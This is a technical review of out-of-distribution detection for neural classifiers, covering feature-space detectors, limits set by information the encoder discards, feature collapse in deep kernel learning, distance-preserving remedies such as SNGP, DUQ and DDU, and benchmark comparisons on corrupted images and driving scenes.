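# Out-of-distribution detectors and the information their representations discard

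## How feature-space detectors work and what they inherit from the features

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of deciding whether a new input to a machine-learning model comes from the same distribution as the model's training data. It is needed because most models return an answer for any input. A classifier whose only labels are "cat" and "dog" will assign one of them to a photograph of an aeroplane, sometimes with high confidence. A detector runs beside the model and flags such inputs so that a person or a simpler fallback system can take over. Researchers have proposed detectors for machines such as self-driving cars, surgical robots and landing drones.

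Raw inputs are hard to compare because even two photographs of the same cat, taken a step apart, differ in almost every pixel. Most detectors therefore use the model's internal representation of the input. In a neural classifier, an encoder f turns an input x into a vector of numbers f(x), called the features. A final layer, the head, turns the features into one score per class, called a logit, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one. Chemists often use a fixed recipe instead of a learned encoder, and call their version of the check the applicability domain. Either way, the encoder keeps some properties of the input and drops others, so a detector computed from the features cannot use the dropped properties.

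### Four common detectors

The usual baseline comes from Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, who simply took the largest class probability. With ℓ_c for the logit of class c,

MSP(x) = max over c of exp(ℓ_c) / Σ_j exp(ℓ_j)

and a low value counts as a sign of an OOD input. The number means little in isolation. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its average confidence was 91%. Real digits mostly scored higher still, which is why the method works at all.

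Softmax also throws something away. If every logit rises by the same amount, the probabilities do not change: logits of (10, 0) and (3, −7) give identical confidence. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that keeps the overall height of the logits, the energy:

E(x) = −log Σ_j exp(ℓ_j)

This omits a temperature constant, which is set to one here. The two pairs of logits above have energies of about −10 and −3, and the input with the higher energy is more likely to be out-of-distribution. Liu and colleagues show two real images, one in-distribution and one out-of-distribution, with confidences of 1.0 and 0.99 but energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

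The other two detectors skip the head and measure distance among the features themselves. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, fitted a Gaussian cloud to the training features of each class, with its own mean μ_c and a covariance matrix S that all classes share. The score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean:

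M(x) = min over c of (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ S⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

The matrix S⁻¹ rescales each direction by how much the training data vary along it, so a small step counts as large in a direction where the data hardly vary.

Real features need not form Gaussian clouds, and Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, dropped the assumption. They scale every feature vector to length one, z(x) = f(x)/‖f(x)‖, and take the distance to the k-th closest training vector:

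r_k(x) = ‖z(x) − z_(k)‖

For CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, they used k = 50.

All four need a threshold, which engineers commonly set on in-distribution data alone so that the detector accepts 95% of those inputs. FPR@95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts at that threshold. ("Positive" in this literature means in-distribution, so an accepted OOD input is a false positive.) AUROC needs no threshold. It is the probability that the detector scores a random OOD input as stranger than a random in-distribution one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the inputs, which is why the digit classifier that was 91% confident on noise still had an AUROC of 0.90 for detecting it.

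On CIFAR-10, Sun and colleagues measured an FPR@95, averaged over five OOD image datasets, of 37.9% for the Mahalanobis distance and 29.2% for nearest neighbours on the same network. When they trained a network with an objective that pulls images of the same class together in feature space, the nearest-neighbour figure fell to 11.1%. Changing the features thus lowered the false positive rate by 18 points, about twice the 9 points gained by changing the detection rule. In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) tested a much larger set of networks and detectors and also found that the best detector depends on the network's features. They described each network by eight measurements of neural collapse, the tendency of all training examples of a class to converge on one feature vector late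 in training. From these measurements, they could predict a shortlist of detectors that would do well on a network without using any OOD data for it.

### What the encoder drops, no later step can restore

Each of these scores has the form

s(x) = g(f(x))

where g stands for everything after the encoder: the Mahalanobis formula, the neighbour search, or the head followed by softmax or energy. Take two inputs x and x′ that the encoder maps to the same vector, f(x) = f(x′). Then g receives the same vector both times, so s(x) = s(x′). If x is a training example that the detector accepts, the detector accepts x′ too.

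The argument holds for any g. Even a large network trained on thousands of examples of the exact anomaly in x′ would give both inputs the same score. Such a pair is an exact collision.

In a toy example, inputs have two coordinates and the training points are (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 0) and (3, 0). The encoder keeps only the first coordinate, and the detector measures the distance to the nearest training feature. The input (9, 0) has feature 9 and distance 6, so the detector correctly flags it. The input (1, 50) has feature 1, the same as the training point (1, 0), so its distance is zero, even though it lies at least 50 units from every training point and the training set spans only 3. The detector scores an ordinary new input such as (1.4, 0), at distance 0.4, as more unusual than (1, 50).

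Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that detectors using logits have the same limitation, because the head computes the logits from the features. Where the features of out-of-distribution and in-distribution inputs overlap, the logits overlap too.

For detectors that use more than the final features, the argument has to start earlier in the network. Lee and colleagues added two such refinements to the Mahalanobis distance. One combines distances from all the network's layers. The other nudges the input in the direction that most improves its score and then scores the nudged version, so the result depends on the slope of the encoder around x as well as on f(x). With a CIFAR-10 network and photographs of house numbers as the OOD set, the plain distance on final features had an FPR@95 of 45.5%. Using all layers reduced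 it to 8.6%, nudging reduced it to 7.7%, and the two together reduced it to 3.6%. These gains fit the idea that early layers hold details that later ones weaken. But the combined layers are themselves a longer representation, and two inputs that agree in every layer still get the same layer scores. Neither refinement helps in the toy case, because there is no earlier layer and the encoder's slope along the second coordinate is zero everywhere.

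### How much a partial loss costs

Exact collisions are an extreme case. More often, the features of in-distribution and OOD inputs overlap only partly, and the total variation distance T measures how far apart the two feature distributions are. T is the largest difference, over all regions of feature space, between the share of in-distribution inputs that land in a region and the share of OOD inputs that do. It ranges from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 1, when they don't overlap.

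A detector with a threshold marks out one such region, the set of feature vectors it accepts. Its true-positive rate is the share of in-distribution inputs in that region and its false-positive rate the share of OOD inputs, so

true-positive rate − false-positive rate ≤ T

whatever the detector. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, use this bound, a form of Le Cam's lemma from statistics, for telling machine-written text from human text, but nothing in it is specific to text.

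The encoder f cannot increase T, by the data-processing inequality. Every region of feature space corresponds to a region of input space, namely all the inputs that f sends there. But a region of input space has no counterpart in feature space if it contains only one of two inputs that f maps to the same features. T is the largest difference over all regions, and feature space has fewer of them, so T cannot be larger there. Photographs of cats and of aeroplanes hardly overlap as images, so T is close to 1 at the input. After an encoder that dropped most of what separates them, T might be 0.30.

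Suppose it is 0.30. A detector that accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs must then accept at least 0.95 − 0.30 = 65% of the OOD ones. For the AUROC, plot the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold varies. The curve cannot rise above the line that runs T above the diagonal, which cuts off a triangle with two sides of length 1 − T in the top left corner of the unit square. So

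AUROC ≤ 1 − (1 − T)²/2 = 1 − 0.49/2 = 0.755

Chakraborty and colleagues write the same bound as 1/2 + T − T²/2.

They also call it tight, because a detector that compares the two likelihoods attains it. This detector always reaches a gap of T at one threshold, but it reaches the AUROC ceiling only if 70% of each distribution falls in a shared region where the two are identical and the remaining 30% falls where the other distribution has no probability. Otherwise, the best possible detector has a lower AUROC, though never below 1/2 + T/2, which is 0.65 here. The best possible detector also requires both distributions, while a real one has only the training data.

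Pooling inputs can help a monitor detect a lasting change, such as a dirty camera lens. Chakraborty and colleagues show that if all the inputs in a batch come from one source and T is above zero, the total variation distance between batches approaches 1 exponentially fast as the batch grows. In the special case above, the distance is 1 − 0.7ⁿ for n independent inputs, which is 0.97 for ten inputs. Pooling doesn't help detect a single odd input among normal ones, and it doesn't help at all if T is zero.

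Some of the literature states the loss in terms of mutual information, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose a fair coin decides whether the input comes from inside or outside the training distribution. The outcome has one bit of uncertainty, and the features can remove no more of it than the raw input could. In the special case they remove 0.3 bits, because they reveal the outcome completely for 30% of inputs and reveal nothing about it for the rest. When the mutual information is zero, the coin and the features are independent, T is zero, and every detector that uses only the features has an AUROC of 0.5. The same measure applies to a single property, such as background colour, but only on data in which the property varies. In the toy training set the second coordinate is always 0, so it has zero mutual information with any features, even ones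 that record it perfectly.

### Absent, or present with little weight

The bound applies to the best possible g. An actual g may do far worse than the features allow, so a missed anomaly can result from either the features or g. Li and colleagues call the first problem indistinguishable features, where in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs overlap, and the second irrelevant features, which obscure the few that would distinguish those inputs.

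If the toy encoder instead kept both coordinates but divided the second by 1,000, the input (1, 50) would have the features (1, 0.05). That is only 0.05 from a training point, so a detector using plain distance would still accept it. The features would retain all the information, though, and a rule that multiplied the second feature by 1,000 would catch the input. The Mahalanobis distance makes this sort of correction automatically, provided the training data vary at least slightly in the shrunken direction. However, it can miss an anomaly in one feature when there are many others. With 512 independent Gaussian features, the squared distance of an ordinary input averages 512, with a standard deviation of 32. If an input lies five standard deviations out on one feature and is normal on the others, that feature contributes only 25 to the total. This is less than the ordinary variation in the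 total, so the detector is likely to miss an anomaly that would be obvious from that feature alone.

The features can lack a property, or they can contain it but the distance gives it too little weight. Feature collapse, in which a learned encoder maps OOD inputs onto or near the features of training inputs, can cause either problem. Correcting the weighting requires a better g, although Li and colleagues argue that nobody can choose the right weights without examples of the anomaly. If the property is missing from the features, the detector needs a different encoder or access to the input itself.

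A poor detection score does not show whether the features lack the relevant distinction or contain it but have it obscured by other variation. Li and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 images of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance. They attribute this to feature overlap, since the task did not require the network to learn what distinguishes a dog from a cat. That is plausible, but the score would be much the same if the distinction were present but obscured. A more direct test, which they apply to larger networks, is to train a separate classifier on labelled features from both groups. If it can tell the groups apart, the features contain the distinction.

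### "Is the input new?" and "will the model be wrong?"

Whether a missed novelty does harm depends on the task. In the toy case, the model outputs 1 for the input (1, 50), and the detector does not flag it. If the correct answer is the first coordinate, the output is right and the miss is harmless. If the correct answer is the sum of the coordinates, 51, the output is wrong and the miss is dangerous. The training data fit both rules equally well because the second coordinate was always 0, so telling a harmless miss from a dangerous one requires knowledge of the task from outside the training data.

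The prediction head also uses f(x), so two inputs that f maps to the same features get the same prediction as well as the same detector score. If their correct answers are the same, the model is right about both or wrong about both, so it is appropriate to accept or reject them together. If their correct answers differ, the model is wrong about at least one of them, but the detector still has to accept both or reject both.

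Hendrycks and Gimpel listed error prediction and OOD detection as two problems and scored their baseline on each. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, go further and argue that safety monitors should predict only errors. They define a model's scope as the set of inputs on which it is correct, and call everything else out-of-model-scope. Their clearest example uses a CIFAR-10 classifier and progressively brighter copies of the test images. Accuracy is 93.7% on the originals and 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9% at brightness factors of 2, 3 and 4. A perfect OOD detector that treated images at factor 2 as out-of-distribution would discard all the predictions on them, though four in five were right. It would also accept every original image, including the 6.3% that the model gets wrong.

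Guérin and colleagues acknowledge that the argument has less force when an input belongs to a class the model has no label for. The model cannot classify such an input correctly, so rejecting it is never a waste, and discarding a property that distinguishes the new class is always dangerous in this sense. Even so, a novelty detector is not designed to catch errors on familiar inputs. The benchmark by Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier suggests that the difference between detecting novelty and detecting errors matters in practice too. Simple probability scores were best at catching misclassified inputs on both kinds of network tested, while the leading OOD detectors varied with the network and with how far the foreign images were from the training data.

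Work on vision-based aircraft landing has adopted the idea of out-of-model-scope monitoring. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) treats it as a separate category and, following Guérin and colleagues, regards OOD detection as at best a rough proxy for model error. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) defines the term more narrowly, counting an input as in scope if the network's representation contains the features on which the final prediction has been shown to rely. If those features are missing, the system should discard the prediction. This test can catch an image that looks valid and yields a confident output but doesn't activate those features. Because the test depends only on the representation, it still passes an image that activates all the expected features and is unusual only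 in something the encoder never recorded.

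## Deep kernel learning: feature collapse and the distance-preserving remedy

A Gaussian process is a statistical model that predicts an unknown function and attaches an error bar to every prediction. It needs a kernel, a formula for how strongly the function's values at two inputs should correlate. The usual choice is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel,

k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖² / 2l²)

which equals 1 when the inputs coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The length scale l controls how fast it falls. Suppose the model has seen one training point, the observation noise has variance 0.1, and a new input has kernel correlation ρ with that point. The variance of the prediction is then

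1 − ρ²/1.1

or 0.09 on top of the training point and 1 far away from it, the same as before the model had seen any data. A Gaussian process thus has a novelty detector built in.

For photographs, ‖a − b‖ would be a distance between pixels, which is a poor guide to similarity. Deep kernel learning therefore applies the kernel to features, k(f(x), f(x′)), and trains the encoder f together with the Gaussian process. The error bar then depends on x only through f(x). If f gives an aeroplane the same features as a cat in the training set, ρ is 1 and the variance is 0.09, as if the aeroplane had been in the training set. Any encoder might do this by accident, but according to van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, the training objective in deep kernel learning pushes the encoder towards it.

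### Why the training objective rewards collapse

Training maximises the probability that the Gaussian process assigns to the N training labels y. Its logarithm is, up to a constant,

log p(y) = −½ log|C| − ½ yᵀC⁻¹y, with C = s(K + νI)

where K holds the kernel correlations between all pairs of training points, ν is the noise, s is an overall scale and |C| is the determinant of C. The second term measures how well the model fits the labels, and the first penalises flexible models. Training also chooses s. A larger s improves the fit term and worsens the penalty, and at the best s the fit term is exactly −N/2 whatever the features are. Once it has settled there, the encoder can raise the objective only through the penalty, and the part of the penalty that depends directly on the features is the log determinant of K + νI.

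With two training points and noise 0.1, the matrix has 1.1 on the diagonal and ρ off it, so

|K + 0.1 I| = 1.1² − ρ² = 1.21 − ρ²

The determinant is 1.21 when the features are far apart (ρ = 0) and 0.21 when they coincide (ρ = 1), so merging the two points adds ½ log(1.21/0.21) = 0.88 to the objective. A neural encoder can obtain this gain by moving the points together, whereas an ordinary Gaussian process has fixed inputs. If training can also shrink the noise to zero, the determinant of the merged pair approaches zero and the objective grows without limit. In practice, only the network's finite capacity prevents this.

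The determinant alone would favor merging a cat with a truck as much as merging two cats. The labels affect the objective through s, whose best value depends on how well the kernel matrix explains them. With both effects included, merging the two points raises the objective by 1.52 if their labels are equal (1 and 1) and lowers it by 1.52 if they are opposite (1 and −1). The objective therefore favors merging training points that share a label, which resembles the neural collapse of ordinary classifiers.

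The argument so far covers only training points, and extending it to out-of-distribution inputs is less formal. The objective has no term for inputs outside the training set. But an encoder that maps two cat images to the same point by ignoring what distinguishes them will ignore the same properties in every other input. Van Amersfoort and colleagues illustrate the effect on a two-dimensional problem with two clusters of training points. An unconstrained network mapped the whole plane onto a line, and a point from a region with no training data landed on one of the clusters.

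### Two ways to keep distances

The proposed remedy is to make the encoder roughly preserve distances. A map f is bi-Lipschitz if there are positive constants L₁ and L₂ such that, for all inputs x and x′,

L₁‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L₂‖x − x′‖

The lower bound stops different inputs from mapping to the same features and keeps distant inputs apart. The upper bound stops a small change in the input from causing a large change in the features, which helps the model generalise. The upper bound alone does not prevent collapse, since an encoder that returns the same vector for every input satisfies it.

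The first of the methods built on this idea was deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ), from van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*, who also coined the term feature collapse. DUQ keeps one centre e_c per class, a running average of that class's training features, and scores an input by its kernel value for each class:

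K_c(x) = exp(−‖W_c f(x) − e_c‖² / 2nσ²)

Here W_c is a learned matrix, n the length of e_c and σ a length scale. The largest K_c gives the predicted class, and if even that one is small, the input counts as novel. To keep the encoder sensitive, training adds a gradient penalty,

λ (‖∇ₓ Σ_c K_c(x)‖² − 1)²

which pushes the slope of the summed kernel values, as the input changes, towards 1 from both sides. A version that punished only steep slopes left patches of false confidence outside the training data in a two-dimensional test.

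The penalty does not impose a lower bound on distances. It acts only on the sum of the K_c, which at any input has a slope in one direction. A small photograph has 3,072 pixel values, so the penalty does not stop the encoder from ignoring all changes in the other 3,071 directions. Van Amersfoort and colleagues call their explanation of why the penalty works speculative and say that collapse still seems mathematically possible.

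The second approach builds the constraint into the layers. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, introduced the spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP) for residual networks, whose blocks add a correction to their own input: h(x) = x + g(x). Suppose the correction g never stretches a distance by more than a factor L. Then

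‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≥ ‖x − x′‖ − ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ ≥ (1 − L)‖x − x′‖

and by the same reasoning the distance grows by at most a factor 1 + L. If L is below 1, each block is bi-Lipschitz, and so is a stack of them. To hold L down, SNGP uses spectral normalisation. The spectral norm of a weight matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. After each training step, the method estimates this norm and shrinks the matrix if the norm exceeds a chosen coefficient c. The final layer is an approximate Gaussian process, so the output depends on distances in a feature space that is meant to reflect distances between inputs.

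Two successors kept the normalised residual network and changed what sits on top of it. The first, deterministic uncertainty estimation (DUE), is the method of the 2021 paper. It approximates the Gaussian process with a few learned "inducing points" that stand in for the training set (ten are enough for CIFAR-10). SNGP instead approximates the kernel with a fixed number of random features, and such a model becomes certain everywhere given enough data. In a one-dimensional test with a gap in the training data, SNGP's error bars in the gap were wide after 1,000 examples and almost vanished after a million, while DUE's stayed about the same. The second successor, deep deterministic uncertainty (DDU), drops the Gaussian process. In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) train an ordinary softmax classifier with spectral normalisation and then fit one Gaussian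 to the features of each class. This is close to the Mahalanobis detector of the previous section, except that every class has its own covariance matrix and the encoder is regularised.

### How much of the improvement comes from the constraint

The DUE paper provides the most striking evidence. It trains two earlier forms of deep kernel learning, SV-DKL and GPDNN, on CIFAR-10 with and without the constraint, and measures how well their uncertainty separates CIFAR-10 test images from photographs of house numbers (the SVHN dataset). The constraint raised SV-DKL's AUROC from 0.498, about chance, to 0.959, and GPDNN's from 0.876 to 0.958. Both unconstrained models classified CIFAR-10 with nearly 94% accuracy, so their ordinary test results would not have revealed the problem.

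But the comparison changes both the architecture and the constraint. The unconstrained models used VGG-19, an older network without residual connections, while the constrained ones used a Wide ResNet with spectral normalisation. Residual connections carry the input forward past every block, so they may preserve information with or without normalisation. In the same paper, an unconstrained Wide ResNet with a softmax head scored 0.932, compared with 0.958 for DUE and 0.967 for an ensemble of five plain networks. The paper doesn't test a deep-kernel model on an unnormalised Wide ResNet, which would separate the two effects. Mukhoti and colleagues also change both at once in one demonstration, which shows that feature densities for digits and for clothing overlap in two older networks and separate in a normalised residual one.

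The SNGP paper does run the missing experiment, with its own kind of Gaussian process. It reports the area under the precision-recall curve, which like AUROC is 1 for perfect separation but whose chance level depends on the mix of inputs. For a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 and tested against house numbers, the area was 0.781 with a standard head, 0.974 with normalisation alone, 0.976 with the Gaussian process alone, and 0.990 with both. Either addition alone gave nearly the whole gain, and adding normalisation to the Gaussian process raised the area by only 0.014. When the network was trained on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the area was 0.882 with the standard head, 0.879 with normalisation alone, 0.876 with the Gaussian process alone, and 0.923 with both. In this case neither addition helped on its own, as one would expect if a distance-based output needs features in which distances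 are meaningful.

DUQ's own ablation gives weaker support for the gradient penalty. With CIFAR-10 as the training data and house numbers as the novel data, the penalty raised the AUROC from 0.861 to 0.927 but lowered accuracy by one percentage point. An ordinary softmax network of the same design scored 0.906. Two thirds of the gain therefore made up for a loss caused by DUQ's own objective, presumably because it pulled varied images of a class onto one centre. When the training data were clothing images and the novel data were digits, the penalty made little difference. The AUROC was 0.948 without it, 0.955 at the best weight, and 0.934 at the largest weight tried.

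These same-network comparisons support a real but moderate benefit from the constraint for models with a distance-based output. None of them shows a gain close to the increase from 0.498 to 0.959.

### What the guarantee is worth

The theory promises more than a moderate benefit, since a true lower bound would make collapse impossible. The promise weakens quickly with depth. The factors multiply from block to block, so ten blocks with L = 0.9 give

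L₁ = 0.1¹⁰ = 0.0000000001 and L₂ = 1.9¹⁰ ≈ 613

Two inputs 50 units apart are then certain to have different features, but the difference may be as small as five billionths of a unit, which is too small for any detector to use. In the terms of the previous section, the property is formally present but has almost no weight. Real networks may stay far from this worst case, but the theorem does not guarantee that they will.

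In practice, even this bound usually does not apply. According to Smith, Huang and colleagues (2021) in *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?*, most work in this line sets the coefficient c between 3 and 6 because smaller values hurt accuracy. DUE uses 3. Once L can reach 1, the bound guarantees nothing, because the lower factor 1 − L is zero or negative. For example, if g(x) = −x, then L = 1 and the block x + g(x) returns zero for every input. SNGP also normalises only the convolutions, not the batch normalisation steps that rescale values between them. In ordinary Wide ResNets, according to the DUE paper, these steps can stretch distances by a factor of up to about 12, and 95% of their channels stretch by a factor of more than 1. DUE therefore normalises them as well.

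A further objection holds for any coefficient. A CIFAR image has 3,072 numbers (32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each), and the Wide ResNet in DUE outputs 640 features. Smith and colleagues prove that no map into fewer dimensions can be bi-Lipschitz. In fact, no continuous map from 3,072 dimensions to 640 can be one-to-one on the whole space, and neural networks of this kind are continuous. A continuous map from a plane to a line shows why. As a point moves once around a circle in the plane, the output must climb from its lowest value to its highest and come back down, so it takes every value in between at least twice, at different points of the circle. In higher dimensions the same conclusion follows from a theorem that Brouwer proved in the early twentieth century. Every encoder of this shape therefore maps some different inputs to exactly the same features, however it is trained.

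Photographs fill only a thin part of the space of pixel arrays, and a map can be one-to-one on that part without being one-to-one on the whole space. Liu, Lin and colleagues state their condition for such a "data manifold" and note that distances can be approximately preserved even when the dimension is greatly reduced. This is a sound defense of the method for inputs on the manifold, but it gives no assurance about inputs off the manifold, which a novelty detector is partly meant to catch.

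### What survives downsampling

If the networks cannot be bi-Lipschitz, something else must explain why they still detect novelty rather well. Smith and colleagues look for the explanation in the frequency content of images. Broad shapes and gradual shading are low frequencies, and fine texture is high frequencies. Convolutional networks shrink an image in steps, each of which amounts to an ordinary convolution followed by discarding, say, every second pixel. Discarding those pixels turns stripes one pixel wide into a uniform patch, indistinguishable from one that was uniform to begin with, but preserves a slow gradient from dark to light.

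Their main theorem states that a residual block preserves distances between the low-frequency parts of two inputs, up to a constant factor, if two conditions hold. The correction g must shrink distances (L below 1), and the difference between the two inputs must be mostly low-frequency, both at the input and at every later layer. In a network that halves the resolution twice, "low" means below a quarter of the highest frequency that the original image can hold.

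They then checked both the condition and the conclusion on small Wide ResNets. On images of clothing (FashionMNIST), the low-frequency condition held for 86% of the inputs, but for only 18% to 54% at the intermediate layers. The conclusion still held in networks with L below 1, where the correction always shrank low-frequency distances, as the theorem requires. With coefficients of 3, 6 and 9, it held in 85% to 100% of cases, depending on the block.

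The results so far favour the remedy, but networks with no spectral normalisation also satisfied the conclusion in 86% to 100% of cases, about as often as those with a coefficient of 9. The preservation of low frequencies seems to come largely from the trained residual networks themselves, and normalisation makes it stricter. That would fit the strong performance of the plain Wide ResNet in the DUE paper.

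Smith and colleagues also searched for collisions directly. Their algorithm starts from an image, takes a small random step, removes the part that would change the distance in feature space, and repeats. After many steps, the image has moved far in pixel space, but its features have hardly changed. The search succeeded on standard networks even when it could alter only low frequencies, so the protection fails against deliberate search. Filters that removed high frequencies after every block stopped the low-frequency collisions but greatly reduced accuracy.

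Pixel distance may also be the wrong distance to preserve. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, brightening a whole CIFAR image by 0.1 moves it by 0.1 × √3,072 ≈ 5.5 units, while turning a three-by-three patch from black to white moves it by √27 ≈ 5.2. A perfectly distance-preserving encoder would therefore place the brightened image farther from the original than the patched one, even if the white patch was a missing bolt. Liu, Lin and colleagues argue that the two bounds together lead a trained network to preserve semantically meaningful distances instead. The bounds do not guarantee this, because they apply to whichever input distance is chosen, and spectral normalisation uses pixel distance.

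The DUQ paper is more cautious. As in the previous section's toy example, we cannot tell from the training data whether an extreme value of a variable unrelated to the labels matters. A detector should flag an abnormal medical measurement, for instance, but not an extreme temperature on a distant planet. Forcing the encoder to record both variables can make classification harder.

### Tests on corrupted images and driving scenes

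In *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, Postels, Segu and colleagues (2022) tested the remedy more stringently. They examined whether uncertainty is higher on wrong predictions as conditions gradually get worse, whereas earlier work had mostly tested whether the methods detect images from another dataset. They call this calibration and measure it with an AUROC for separating wrong predictions from right ones. Calibration in this sense corresponds to the question "will the model be wrong?" in the previous section.

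They used CIFAR test images with 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur, each at five severities. They also used two tasks in which the network labels every pixel of a street scene, one with corrupted versions of the real photographs in Cityscapes and the other with images from the CARLA driving simulator. In CARLA, the networks trained on midday scenes and were then tested on scenes with the sun sinking below the horizon or with increasing rain. The baselines were the entropy of an ordinary softmax output and an ensemble of separately trained networks.

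| Method | CIFAR-10, corrupted | CIFAR-100, corrupted | Cityscapes, corrupted | CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.782 | 0.762 | 0.815 | 0.854 |
| Ensemble | 0.850 | 0.824 | 0.835 | 0.863 |
| SNGP | 0.833 | 0.788 | 0.833 | 0.853 |
| DUQ | 0.773 | did not converge | did not converge | did not converge |
| MIR | 0.790 | 0.726 | 0.729 | 0.744 |
| DDU | 0.673 | 0.635 | 0.731 | 0.467 |

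DDU scored 0.467 on CARLA, slightly worse than guessing. If anything, it rated the pixels it misclassified as slightly more familiar than those it classified correctly. When the sun was below the horizon, the networks tended to label the entire sky as "building". SNGP was the only single-network method to keep up with the softmax baseline. Postels and colleagues write that it consistently beat that baseline, but on CARLA it scored a thousandth lower.

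SNGP and DDU both use spectral normalisation, so the gap between them probably comes more from how they compute uncertainty. SNGP computes it from the predicted class probabilities. DDU uses only the density of the features, which reflects whether an input is unusual but not whether the classifier gives two labels similar probabilities. A poor result for DDU here is therefore partly due to using a novelty detector to predict errors.

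That does not fully excuse DDU, which also did badly at plain novelty detection in the same study. When trained on CIFAR-10 and used to detect images of house numbers, it had an AUROC of 0.663, compared with 0.979 in the original DDU paper. The two studies used different residual networks, and their classifiers reached 88% and 96% accuracy respectively. Because DDU's score depends so much on the training recipe, neither result is a reliable guide to how it will perform with another recipe.

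### Does more regularisation help?

If distance preservation makes these detectors work, strengthening it should improve them, at least up to a point. Postels and colleagues trained each method on handwritten digits at many regularisation strengths, rotated the test digits by up to 180 degrees, and correlated regularisation strength with the quality of the uncertainty estimates. Their quality measure is 0 for a random ordering of predictions and 1 for an ordering that puts all the correct ones first. The rank correlations were −0.83 for DUQ, −0.43 for DDU, 0.61 for SNGP and 0.96 for MIR.

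A larger setting means stronger regularisation in DUQ and MIR but weaker regularisation in DDU and SNGP, where the setting is the coefficient c and a larger value lets the weights stretch distances more. The paper does not specify whether its correlations for DDU and SNGP use the raw coefficient or a reversed one. If they use the raw one, stronger normalisation improved DDU and harmed SNGP; if they use a reversed one, the effects swap. Either way, the same regulariser had opposite effects in the two methods, so the conclusion that there is no consistent benefit doesn't depend on the convention. For DUQ, where the direction is clear, a stronger penalty went with worse uncertainty.

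The hyperparameter settings in the study's appendix also limit what can be concluded from its results. Postels and colleagues chose each hyperparameter to minimise the loss on held-out data of the same kind as the training data. For DUQ, on both digits and CIFAR-10, this gave a penalty weight of 0, which switches the remedy off. The DUQ paper had warned against choosing the weight by accuracy, since accuracy tends to fall as the penalty rises. The DUQ row in the table above therefore shows how the kernel-based output performs without protection from collapse. For SNGP and DDU, the chosen coefficients were 6 or 7, well outside the range in which a lower bound exists. Postels and colleagues tested the remedy as engineers would tune it without access to novel inputs, which is arguably the relevant version, but no candidate network had a tight lower bound.

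Their own explanation is that these regularisers preserve pixel distance, and that pixel distance means little for images.

### Reconstruction as a rival

MIR, the one method whose quality did rise steadily with regularisation, comes from earlier work by Postels and others and makes no attempt to preserve distances. It adds a second network, a decoder, which reads the hidden features during training and tries to redraw the input. The encoder has to serve both the classifier and the decoder:

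total loss = classification loss + weight × reconstruction error

Collapse now has a price. If two training images have the same features, the decoder draws the same picture for both, and that picture must miss at least one of them by half the distance between them or more. Afterwards MIR discards the decoder and fits Gaussians to the features, as DDU does. Training takes about 18% longer than for a plain classifier. Spectral normalisation doubled the training time in the same benchmark, and DUQ's penalty tripled it. (Invertible networks pursue the same aim by forbidding any loss of information before the final classification step.)

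The correlation of 0.96 comes from a small network on handwritten digits, and it does not guarantee strong detection. In the table, MIR scores slightly higher than softmax entropy on corrupted CIFAR-10 (0.790 against 0.782) but lower on the other three tests. It did better at detecting novelty, with an AUROC of 0.916 for house numbers, well above DDU's 0.663 but slightly below SNGP's 0.925.

Reconstruction, too, can discard information, because it only forces the encoder to keep properties that vary in the training data. In the toy example from the previous section, the second coordinate was 0 for every training point. A decoder can output 0 every time without using the features, so the encoder can drop the coordinate without raising the training error, and the input (1, 50) still looks familiar. A residual block with L well below 1 would do better here, because its direct path carries the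 second coordinate forward whether or not it varied in training. Reconstruction also requires choosing a distance to measure the error between the original and its reconstruction. If that distance is a pixel-by-pixel difference, a small but important object again counts for little.

### Larger networks and recent use

The gradient penalty has not scaled well. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) reports that DUQ with a larger network failed to reach reasonable quality on CIFAR-100 and on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, and attributes this to the penalty. DUQ did train after a switch to spectral normalisation and careful tuning. It then detected house numbers with an AUROC of 0.887, but the spread between runs was 0.063, about four times DDU's. Spectral normalisation has a better record. Mukhoti and colleagues found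 DDU on a par with ensembles at telling ImageNet from images chosen to lie outside its classes, and Postels and colleagues had no trouble training SNGP and DDU to label street scenes.

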